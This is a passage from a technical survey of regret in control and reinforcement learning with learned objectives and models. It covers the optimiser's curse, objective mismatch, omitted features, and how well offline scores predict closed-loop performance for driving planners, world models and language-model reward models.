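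| Town centre and river road | 0 | −1.1 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Town centre and ring road | 3.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 3 |

With the first scale, P overvalues the ring road and values the river road correctly. With the second, it values the ring road correctly and undervalues the river road. Both rows describe the same error in P's estimate of the difference between the two roads. Adding undervaluation and overvaluation into a single objective error is therefore safer. A constant added to Ĵ cancels in that sum, but a change of unit does not.

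### Adding the dynamics model

A planner has to predict where its actions will lead before it can score them. Write Ĵ_M(π) for the value of π according to the learned objective when a model M predicts the states. Regret is then the sum of three parts:

objective error = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

model error = [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ_M(π*)] + [Ĵ_M(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)]

optimiser's shortfall = Ĵ_M(π*) − Ĵ_M(π̂)

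A wrong model causes regret in the same two ways as a wrong objective, by making the best policy look worse than it is or the chosen policy look better than it is. The loss from a short planning horizon counts as part of the optimiser's shortfall, because a planner that looks only ten steps ahead does not maximise Ĵ_M over the whole task.

### Swapping in the true parts

In a simulation, engineers can also find the cause of a loss by experiment. They replace the learned cost with the true cost, the learned model with the simulator's equations, or the solver with a stronger one, and measure how far regret falls. The comparator in the experiment with the three masses used the true cost in place of the learned one.

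The results can be misleading when two parts are wrong at once. Suppose a van chooses between route A, which takes 20 minutes and has 10 jolts, and route B, which takes 26 minutes and has 2 jolts. The true cost is minutes plus jolts, so A costs 30 and B costs 28. The learned cost counts each jolt as half a minute, and the traffic model is wrong about A by 3 minutes. The table gives the regret after each swap.

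| Traffic model's error | No swap | True cost only | True model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 17 minutes for A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicts 23 minutes for A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, either error is enough to make the van choose A, so neither swap helps by itself. Whichever part the engineers repair second appears to have caused the whole loss. In the second row, the errors cancel, so repairing the model alone makes the van perform worse.

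Reporting every combination avoids the problem, but three parts require eight runs. Engineers who need a single number for each part can average its effect over all the orders in which they could make the swaps. This average is called the Shapley value. It assigns the cost a regret of 1 in both rows, and the model a regret of 1 in the first row and −1 in the second.

A stronger solver can also increase regret. If the van's solver had time to evaluate only the river road and the town centre under objective P, it would choose the river road and the regret would be zero. With more time it would find the ring road, and the regret would be 3. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) describes a similar effect in learning from recorded decisions, where the learner has results only for the actions that an earlier policy took. This restriction usually adds to the error. But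 if the earlier policy was nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, overfitting to its actions can reduce the error, so the restriction's contribution becomes negative.

### The optimiser's curse

The chosen controller's learned score tends to be too high, even if the learned objective is right on average about every policy. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why, using the example of an analyst who estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

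Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Every option has a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten is 1.54. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for larger numbers:

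expected maximum of n estimates ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

This is about 2.5 for 100 options and 4.9 for a million.

All the options in this example are equally good, so the regret is zero however many there are. With ten options, the three terms of the identity average 0, −1.54 and 1.54. Ben-Haim calls the overestimate "regret", but the overestimate is the difference between one option's estimated and true values.

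The two quantities also behave differently when the options are not equally good. Smith and Winkler considered three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. The first three columns below use figures from their correction to that paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper had understated the overestimates because of a simulation error. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Average overestimate | Average regret |
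|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

As the gap between the options grows, the overestimate shrinks, while regret rises and then falls, because mistakes are harmless when the options are equal and rare when they are far apart. If the estimates are unbiased and the optimiser is perfect, the average regret is never larger than the average overestimate, because undervaluation averages zero and the optimiser's shortfall cannot be positive.

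Wen and colleagues similarly describe learned rewards as the true reward plus independent noise. In practice, though, the errors for similar policies are often correlated. If a learned objective overrates all motorway driving by the same amount, the error does not affect the choice between two motorway routes. Smith and Winkler likewise expect shared errors to reduce the overestimate. If the estimates for two equally good options are always too high or too low by the same amount, choosing between them causes no overestimate on average.

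### Options with little data

The curse is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses learners that cannot collect new data. Suppose one option has a true value of 1 and 100 recorded trials, so the standard error of its estimate is 0.1. Another 100 options each have a true value of 0 and one trial, with a standard error of 1. The highest of those 100 estimates is 2.5 on average, so the learner almost always picks an option worth 0 and has a regret of 1.

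Jin and colleagues recommend subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. With a penalty of three standard errors, the good option scores about 0.7 and the best-looking of the others about −0.5, so the learner nearly always chooses correctly. They prove that if the penalties are at least as large as the errors, the overvaluation term cannot be positive. Regret is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path of the optimal policy, so a lack of data about bad policies doesn't matter as long as the data cover the optimal one.

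*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same idea to rewards learned from comparisons. The method plans with the most pessimistic reward and dynamics consistent with the data. Its regret bound has one term for the reward and one for the dynamics, and both measure how far the pessimistic models underestimate the value of the true optimum.

The opposite rule can be useful while engineers are still collecting data. The MPC planner in *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) learns its reward from people's comparisons and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus leads the controller to try behaviour that its models might be overrating, and people's comparisons can then correct the models. Once the budget for comparisons runs out, the method switches to a policy trained without the bonus.

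Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities should come from. The correction also does not always reduce regret. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, it pulls them towards the same value without changing their order, so the analyst makes the same choice as before, with a more realistic estimate of its value.

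### When small errors are nearly harmless

Consider a system whose state is a single number x. The controller adds u to it at every step, so the next state is x + u, and the true cost is the sum of x² + u² over all future steps. If the controller sets u = −kx, the state shrinks by a factor of 1 − k each time. Adding up the costs from x = 1 gives

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

The lowest cost is 1.618, at a gain k of 0.618. Suppose the learned cost is x² + ru², so the controller uses a control weight of r instead of the true weight of 1. Its gain is then 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4r)).

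| Learned control weight r | Gain k | True cost | Regret as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.602 | 1.619 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.667 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.390 | 1.834 | 13.3% |

A weight that is 10 per cent too high costs almost nothing, and one that is twice the true value costs 3 per cent. The reason is that the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Its slope there is zero, so near the optimum

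regret ≈ ½C″(0.618)(k − 0.618)² ≈ 3.07(k − 0.618)²

A small error in r changes k by about 0.17 times as much, so the regret is roughly 0.09(r − 1)². Doubling a small error therefore roughly quadruples the regret. This approximation overestimates the regret for errors as large as those in the last two rows.

The learned cost can be quite wrong about each controller even when regret is low. With r equal to 2, it puts the cost of the true optimum at 2.07 instead of 1.62, and that of the chosen controller at 2 instead of 1.67. In the identity, these errors are an undervaluation of 0.45 and an overvaluation of −0.33. They mostly cancel, leaving 0.12, and adding the shortfall of −0.07 gives a regret of 0.05.

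Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove a similar result for errors in the dynamics. They study linear systems with quadratic costs and random disturbances, where the controller treats an estimated model as exact. If the estimated matrices are within ε of the true ones, and ε is small enough, regret is at most a constant times ε². Estimation errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times as much data reduces this bound to a tenth. An earlier method that plans for the worst model within the margin of error has a bound proportional to ε, which the same increase in data reduces only to about a third, but its guarantee of stability holds for larger errors.

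The proof assumes the controller knows the true cost, so it does not directly cover a learned one. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, sketch a version of the argument that allows small errors in the cost matrices. That version depends on the same flatness as the example, and they expect similar behaviour wherever the true cost is a smooth function of the controller's settings. The constant in front of ε² may still be large, particularly if even the best controller brings the system to rest slowly.

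### Discrete choices and limits

When the controller chooses between separate options, regret jumps at a threshold instead of growing smoothly with the error. In the earlier choice between routes A and B, the true weight on a jolt is 1. For any learned weight above 0.75, the van takes B, the right route, and has no regret. Just below 0.75, it switches to A and its regret is the full 2 points.

Regret averaged over many decisions can change smoothly, even though the regret of a single decision jumps when the controller switches options. Suppose small gaps between the best two options are about equally common at every size. If engineers halve the errors of the learned objective, the controller picks the wrong option half as often, and each wrong choice adds half as much regret on average. The average regret therefore falls to a quarter.

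Hardt and Recht also give an upper limit on the loss from errors in the dynamics that does not need a smooth problem. It is proportional to the model's largest error in predicting the optimal value of the next state, with a multiplier of 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the formula indicates how much small errors could add up over a long task.

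Limits on the controller's actions can make an error harmless or increase the regret it causes. Suppose that the true cost is (u − 2)² and the force u cannot exceed 1. The best force is 1, at a cost of 1. A controller that learned a cost of (u − 1.8)² would also choose 1 and have no regret. But if it had the right cost and mistakenly used a limit of 0.9, its regret would be 0.21. With a limit of 0.95, the regret would be 0.10. Halving this error only about halves the regret, because the cost curve still slopes at the limit.

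### A feature missing from the learned cost

A learned objective may also leave out something people care about. Collecting more comparisons will not fix this if the fitted function cannot represent the missing feature.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing indefinitely. The learned objective covers only some of the attributes. If optimising it leads to a stable final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the optimiser could otherwise reduce that attribute further and use the resources to increase one that the objective includes.

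Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The learned objective includes only revenue and engagement. The table assumes that no attribute can fall below zero and adds an illustrative starting point.

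| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| True optimum | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Optimum of the learned objective | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Perfect optimisation leaves a regret of 5.9 and a worse result than doing nothing, although utility may rise at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad.

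Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak, because it does not guarantee any harm when the omitted attributes cannot fall very far, and too strong, because it excludes utility functions that have a lowest possible value. In one of Neth's examples, utility is x + y, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, neither attribute can be negative, and the learned objective is x alone. Optimising x gives a utility of about 4.25. The optimum is 6.64, so the regret is about 2.4. Compared with a starting point of x = y = 3, the result is a loss of 1.75, but compared with x = y = 2 it is a gain of 0.25.

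Neth proposes a simpler condition for positive regret against the optimum, which is that every best state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. For the result to be worse than the starting point, some omitted attribute has to matter so much that any state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Including every attribute does not fully solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that values all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which the state the agent values most can still be a catastrophe.

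Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the system to change the omitted attributes. In the table, this would keep utility from falling to 14.1, but with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, no resources are left to increase anything else. Utility would stay at 16 and regret at 4. They prove that the system can reach the optimum if the designers keep replacing the objective. Each new objective has to cover the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, while the system holds the others constant. Neth replies that this requires designers to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that they use a simplified objective because they cannot do this.

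### Controllers that destabilise the system

If a controller makes the state grow at every step, its cost over an infinite run is infinite, and so is its regret against any stable controller. The small-error approximation fails well before the controller becomes unstable.

An error in the model can cause regret. In the earlier example with a single number, suppose that an action u changes the state by bu, but the controller assumes that b is 1 and so uses a gain of 0.618. If b is actually 1.1, the regret is 0.15 per cent of the optimal cost. If b is 3, the controller's cost is more than four times the optimal cost. If b is above 3.24, each correction overshoots zero and leaves the state further away than it was before, so the state never settles.

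In that example, no positive control weight could destabilise the system as long as the model was right and the controller planned for the whole future. With a short horizon, a wrong weight can destabilise it. Suppose that the state doubles at each step unless the controller acts, so the next state is 2x + u, and that the true cost is x² + 0.9u². A planner that looks only one step ahead chooses u to minimise ru² + (2x + u)², which makes the next state 2r/(1 + r) times the current one. The state shrinks by about 5 per cent per step with the true weight of 0.9, but grows by about 5 per cent with a learned weight of 1.1. After 100 steps from x = 1, the state is about 0.004 with the true weight and about 105 with the learned one.

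## How well offline scores predict closed-loop regret

A closed-loop test of one driving planner can take hours, and tests with people take longer. Engineers with dozens of candidate controllers, reward functions or dynamics models therefore often rank them by an offline score, which they can compute from existing data. The ranking is useful if the top candidates also have low regret, but sometimes they don't. In the experiment with the three masses, going from 60 to 100 comparisons slightly raised the learned cost's accuracy while regret roughly doubled.

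### Why a fixed dataset can mislead

As in the nuPlan tests, a score on recorded data may not cover the states that the controller reaches. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues point out in *Mismatched No More* that even if a model is almost always right, the agent may head for the few situations that the model gets wrong. Conversely, a poor model may do no harm if the agent avoids the situations where the model is wrong.

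Most offline scores are averages, so they weight each error by how often the situation occurs, regardless of its effect on decisions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 driving choices, 990 during ordinary lane keeping and 10 at merges. Each choice has two options, and the better one is worth 1 point more. Objective A's values are off by 0.2 points for every option during lane keeping and exact at merges. Objective B's values are exact during lane keeping but 1.5 points too high for the worse option at every merge. B has the lower mean squared error, 0.011 against 0.040, but it leads to more regret. A's errors can change the difference between two options by at most 0.4 points, so a controller that optimises A always chooses correctly. A controller that optimises B chooses wrongly at every merge and loses 10 points in total.

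Small deviations can also build up. Three planners might each steer 2 centimetres too far left at every step when the car is on the recorded path. Their open-loop scores are identical, but in closed loop the result depends on what each planner does once the car is off the path. A planner that removes a tenth of the offset at every step keeps the car within 20 centimetres of the path. One that ignores the offset is a metre away after 50 steps. One that mishandles the unfamiliar position and adds a tenth of the offset at every step is 23 metres away after the same 50 steps.

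### The discovery of objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied controllers that know the reward function but must learn the dynamics. The usual way to train a dynamics model is to maximise its log-likelihood, the sum of log p(s′ | s, a) over recorded transitions from state s to state s′ after action a. The controller then uses the model to find actions with high reward. This training objective does not depend on which predictions the controller will need.

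The researchers trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, the half cheetah. They compared each model's log-likelihood with the reward its controller earned, averaged over ten trials. On data from expert trajectories, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. This relationship broke down as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data from across the whole space.

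Lambert and colleagues also looked for a model with a good offline score and a bad controller. They started from a cart-pole model whose controller earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, a regret of 78 against the original controller, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a high likelihood does not rule out a large regret, but it doesn't show how often the two occur together, because the researchers searched for this failure.

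The mismatch also affects when to stop training. With data from a grid over the cart-pole's state space, the reward peaked long before the error on held-out data reached its minimum. After 500 passes through the data, that error was still falling, but the controllers had already become worse. Calculating the likelihood on complete trajectories instead of randomly shuffled transitions made it track the reward slightly better.

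There is a theoretical reason to expect accurate models to help, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Let J_M(π) be the value of policy π under the true dynamics M, and J_M̂(π) its value under the learned model. Then

|J_M̂(π) − J_M(π)| ≤ [√2 γR_max / (1 − γ)²] × (√ε_M + 2√ε_π)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε_M is the model's average error, measured as a KL divergence, over the states that the data-collecting policy visited. The other error term, ε_π, is an upper limit on how far π departs from that policy in any state. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and both error terms are 0.01, the bound is 38. But values can only lie between −10 and 10, so they can never differ by more than 20, and the bound is uninformative. A perfect model would remove only a third of it, because the rest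 comes from π's departure from the data-collecting policy, and π has to depart from that policy to improve on it.

### Training for the decision

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to reduce the mismatch, mostly by changing what the model learns to do. The simplest change is to weight the data. Lambert and colleagues multiplied the loss on each cart-pole transition by a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from an expert trajectory. The controller then learned the task from less data, although results became more variable with larger datasets. But Lambert and colleagues call the method impractical when the optimal trajectory is unknown, and engineers who know it seldom need to learn a controller. Weighting by reward instead would make the model accurate near the goal but not on the way there.

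Value-aware learning, which Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed in 2017, replaces the likelihood with the effect of an error on value. If V(s′) is the value of the next state, the loss for one state and action is

(average of V(s′) under the true dynamics − average of V(s′) under the model)²

Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their values are 10, 10 and 0. One model predicts probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another predicts 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The second model scores better on likelihood because its KL divergence from the truth is 0.04, against 0.53 for the first. But the first model predicts the true average value of 9, while the second predicts 8. Value-aware learning therefore ranks the first model higher, because confusing A with B doesn't change the average value when both states are equally good.

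That preference is only as good as V, which a controller with a learned objective has to calculate from that objective. The controller's model may therefore fail to distinguish states that the objective wrongly treats as equal. If engineers later correct the objective, they may have to retrain the model.

Decision-focused learning uses regret itself as the loss. A model predicts the unknown quantities in an optimisation problem, such as travel times, and a solver then chooses a decision. If x̂ is the decision based on the predictions and x* is the best decision in hindsight, the loss is

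true cost of x̂ − true cost of x*

This loss is hard to minimise directly. In the earlier choice between routes A and B, the van's regret was 0 for any learned weight on jolts above 0.75 and 2 points for weights just below 0.75. Small changes in the weight usually don't change the loss, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Training methods therefore use a smoother substitute. They also need the true costs, which engineers can often record for travel times but cannot recover from a passenger's comparisons alone.

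A third approach, differentiable planning, makes the whole planner differentiable so engineers can adjust the model directly to increase the reward. Lambert and colleagues write that this solves the mismatch exactly in theory but has been hard to scale to complex systems.

Another approach is to correct the value the model predicts rather than the model itself. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) that multiplies the return of each simulated trajectory by w, the trajectory's probability under the true dynamics divided by its probability under the model. The average of w × return is then the true value. The method estimates w by training a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. The weights for individual steps multiply, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a trajectory a weight of 117, and a few trajectories can dominate the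 average. To reduce this problem, the method trains the model to generate high-return trajectories more often than they really occur.

### Judging a metric by the regret of its choices

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) measured what engineers lose by trusting an offline score, which a correlation between the score and closed-loop value doesn't directly measure. The study examined models of human behaviour that serve as partners for robots learning by trial and error. Researchers usually judge these models by how closely they resemble recorded people, and the study tested whether the most realistic models also train the best robots.

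The researchers built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained a robot policy with each model, using three random seeds, and tested it against a second set of models fitted to separate recordings. A policy's R is its average reward over all the test models. For each metric, the researchers selected the training model with the most realistic score. The metric's range-normalised regret is 0 if the policy trained with that model has the highest R, and 1 if it has the lowest.

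The table gives results for some of the metrics. Several rows have a range because Jiang and colleagues varied how they summarised the trajectories.

| Metric | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, learned features | 0 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, learned features | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Difference in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
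| Average difference over hand-picked features | 0 | 1.00 |

Fréchet distance compares the averages and spreads of two sets of features, and density measures how closely the generated trajectories cluster around real ones. Choosing the training model by the average difference over hand-picked features gave the best model for driving and the worst for handover. Density worked well for handover, but its result for driving depended on the size of the network that extracted the features.

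Jiang and colleagues compare each metric with a baseline they call random selection, which they calculate by averaging the regret of all the metrics. A metric can beat that average just because the others are poor. The right baseline is the average regret over the candidate models. For handover, the reported regrets of 0, 0.02, 0.07, 0.67 and 1 belong to five of the six models, so choosing at random would give an average regret between 0.29 and 0.46. Fréchet distance did much worse than chance in this task, selecting the worst model in all 14 configurations.

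Training with an accurate model of the test conditions was not always best either. When the test drivers followed a standard rule-based model, the policy trained with that same model scored 26.9, and policies trained with five other driver models scored higher. Some of those policies had trained among drivers that crashed in about half of their simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training among difficult drivers makes a policy more robust, as long as the drivers' behaviour is not too chaotic.

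The choice of test drivers may explain part of this result. R gives equal weight to eight kinds of driver, and five of them come from model types with crash rates of 45 to 98 per cent. A policy that can cope with reckless traffic has an advantage in such a test, but real motorways contain far fewer reckless drivers. The study shows that realism metrics are unreliable guides to this particular R, but not that they would be equally unreliable in a test with real people.

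### An offline predictor that did not survive

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) withdrew a claim about offline prediction that they had made in earlier versions of *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*. They had trained a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards, on 872 human attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. They saved 100 checkpoints during training and tested each in closed loop with an MPC planner over 20 landings. In their original run, the average return, smoothed over neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at 153 and then collapsed, while the error on held-out data kept falling.

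The earlier versions proposed finding the good checkpoints offline with the Reward Observability Fraction. Let r be the gradient of the learned reward with respect to the model's internal state, and let P be the projection onto the directions that affect the next 25 observations. The fraction is ‖Pr‖² / ‖r‖², which is low if the predicted reward depends mostly on parts of the internal state that don't affect those observations. In the original run, the fraction's rank correlation with closed-loop return was −0.71.

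The relationship did not hold in other runs, where the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79. Rescaling the internal state also changes the fraction without changing the model's predictions. In 12 later runs, a warning rule that Smolyanskiy and Shock had fixed in advance caught two collapses, missed six and raised one false alarm.

They then tried 27 offline metrics, each summarised in four ways, on 17 training runs. With 108 candidates and so few runs, some will match the closed-loop results by luck. To allow for this, they repeatedly shuffled those results among the runs and recorded the strongest correlation any candidate reached each time. None of the 108 did better than chance by this standard. The best had a correlation of 0.82 in the original runs, and between −0.17 and −0.09 in 12 new ones.

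Even runs with the same data, settings and random seed could differ. One collapsed on one type of graphics card, with a final average return of −32, but stayed healthy on another, with a return of 158. In one group of runs, the model with the worst late error on held-out data had by far the best return, 189. Smolyanskiy and Shock think offline metrics may be unable to detect the cause of collapse, because they test recorded states, whereas collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. All the models they checked also made a serious error 25 steps before a crash, predicting a reward of −7 to −10 instead of −100, but because they all made it, it cannot explain why only some of them collapse.

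Several results remain in the latest version. A policy trained entirely inside the world model earned an average of 190 on new landings, against 184 for one trained in the real simulator with about 65 times as much data. The difference is within the noise, so the paper now describes the two as equal, where earlier versions said the first was better. The policies scored 217 and 193 on the landings that Smolyanskiy and Shock had used to choose them. Selection can therefore inflate closed-loop scores too, so the final test needs new episodes. A theorem about which parts of the internal state can be inferred from observations also remains, but it makes no prediction about collapse.

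The negative result comes mainly from one small task and doesn't rule out an offline predictor, but it shows that a strong correlation from a single run can easily mislead. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of closed-loop tests instead.

### Judging world models by decisions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that the field has forgotten the lesson of objective mismatch. Many recent world models generate video, and researchers often judge them by how realistic the video looks. Yu and colleagues accept this for a model meant to make video, but if a paper presents its model as a tool for controlling robots, they want evidence about what happens when a robot uses it.

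One proposed framework sorts the evidence about a model into eight levels. The lowest four cover realistic images, agreement with recorded futures, agreement with instructions and plausible physics. The fifth tests whether the predicted outcome changes correctly when the action changes. The last three test whether the model predicts rewards, ranks existing policies correctly and leads to better decisions. A model can do well at a high level and poorly at a low one, because a planner may not need realistic images.

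Their survey includes roughly forty papers on models for control or policy evaluation. Only about a dozen report whether the model ranks policies correctly, and almost none report what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap, the difference between a policy's predicted and real value after optimisation against the model. In the earlier breakdown of regret, this gap is the amount by which a model and its learned objective overvalue the chosen controller. A test that ranks a fixed set of policies cannot measure it, because optimisation may produce behaviour unlike anything in the set.

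A high final success rate is not enough either, because success also depends on the reward model, the optimiser and the data. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the intermediate levels too.

### What eight driving planners can show

Newer open-loop driving tests try to measure safety and progress instead of distance from a human driver's path. The NAVSIM benchmark gives a planner a recorded scene and scores a single four-second plan with the formula

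collision avoidance × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The offline benchmark multiplies the terms of its score, so a serious violation can reduce the whole score to zero. Its other cars follow their recordings whatever the planner does. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes, the other road users react to the planner. Wang and colleagues collected published results from both benchmarks and found eight planners with complete pairs of scores.

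| Planner | NAVSIM (open loop) | Bench2Drive (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and the two tests rank only 3 of the 28 pairs of planners differently. A correlation this strong would be very unlikely if the two scores were unrelated. But eight planners are too few to estimate it precisely, and a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Even this interval assumes that the planners are a random sample, whereas Wang and colleagues used those for which they could find both scores in published papers.

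Much of the correlation comes from the weaker planners. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, it falls to 0.60, and all three disagreements are in this group. NAVSIM scores are therefore much weaker evidence for choosing between leading planners than the overall correlation suggests. A team that picked the planner with the highest NAVSIM score would choose DriveSuprim, which scores 6.1 points lower in closed loop than SparseDriveV2, a difference of 14 per cent of the range. That difference is uncertain, because the same planner's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

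The sample is also too small to show which parts of the NAVSIM score matter. Progress alone has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress is the best single predictor, but adding a few more planners could change that ranking. They also propose a simpler score, the product of collision avoidance, staying on the road and progress, which matches the full formula's correlation of 0.90. They chose it after seeing these results, and several other simple formulas do equally well, so it needs testing on new planners.

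SafeDrive has the best scores for collision avoidance, staying on the road and time to collision, but it ranks only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, which they say incurs penalties for slow driving. However, the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight scores reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so those penalties should not have lowered SafeDrive's score. Caution may still be the reason, for instance if the car gets stuck when it needs to enter a gap in traffic, but the data don't establish this.

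Wang and colleagues also describe how slow driving could build up into a failure. Over four seconds, driving slightly too slowly might lower the progress score by 2 per cent. On a longer route, the car could miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

For the older measure, distance from the human path, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop scores across seven planners, but the seven pairs they list give −0.14. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller distances should go with better driving. Seven planners are too few to distinguish either figure from zero or from a moderately useful correlation.

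The correlation may also differ within one type of planner. Wang and colleagues cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as one family of models grew. That relationship did not hold across different designs. An open-loop score may therefore help a team compare versions of its own planner, even if it is a poor way to compare that planner with a competitor's.

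### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also use offline tests to choose learned objectives. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test with 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and not previously released. For most prompts, a reward model scores four answers and passes if it gives the only correct one the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Some other prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers, and these check that the reward model doesn't strongly prefer one correct answer to another.

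Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other tests, which covered mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions. The sample is much larger than the eight driving planners, but the reward models are not fully independent because many share training data or a base model.

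The benchmark was less useful for reinforcement learning, in which the reward model changes the language model itself. Malik and colleagues trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. The benchmark identified some of the poorest reward models, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced results close to 60.3.

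Some reward models with top benchmark scores gave much worse results. They had been built from a different model than the one being trained, for example Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

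A likely reason for the contrast is that best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only has to choose among 16 answers of the kind the language model already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the language model towards answers that are rare in any benchmark, and a reward model of a different lineage may score those less reliably. The experiment shows that lineage matters but doesn't establish that this is the reason.

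### Training a second agent

A learned reward function can fail to train a new agent even if the agent trained alongside it did the task well. When researchers learn a reward from comparisons, they often train the agent at the same time, and people compare clips of its current behaviour. To test reward functions learned this way, McKinney, Duan, Krueger and Gleave (2022), in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, used the final reward function to train a new agent from scratch. In both small grid-like problems and simulated robot control, the new agent could fail even though the first had succeeded.

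This can happen, for example, when a robot has to learn to stand before it learns to walk. Early comparisons train the reward function to score standing above lying down, and the first agent learns to stand. Later clips all show walking, so the reward function keeps adjusting to small differences in gait and may become less accurate about lying down. This doesn't affect the first agent, which already walks, but a new agent starts on the floor, where the reward function may now give a high score to rolling around.

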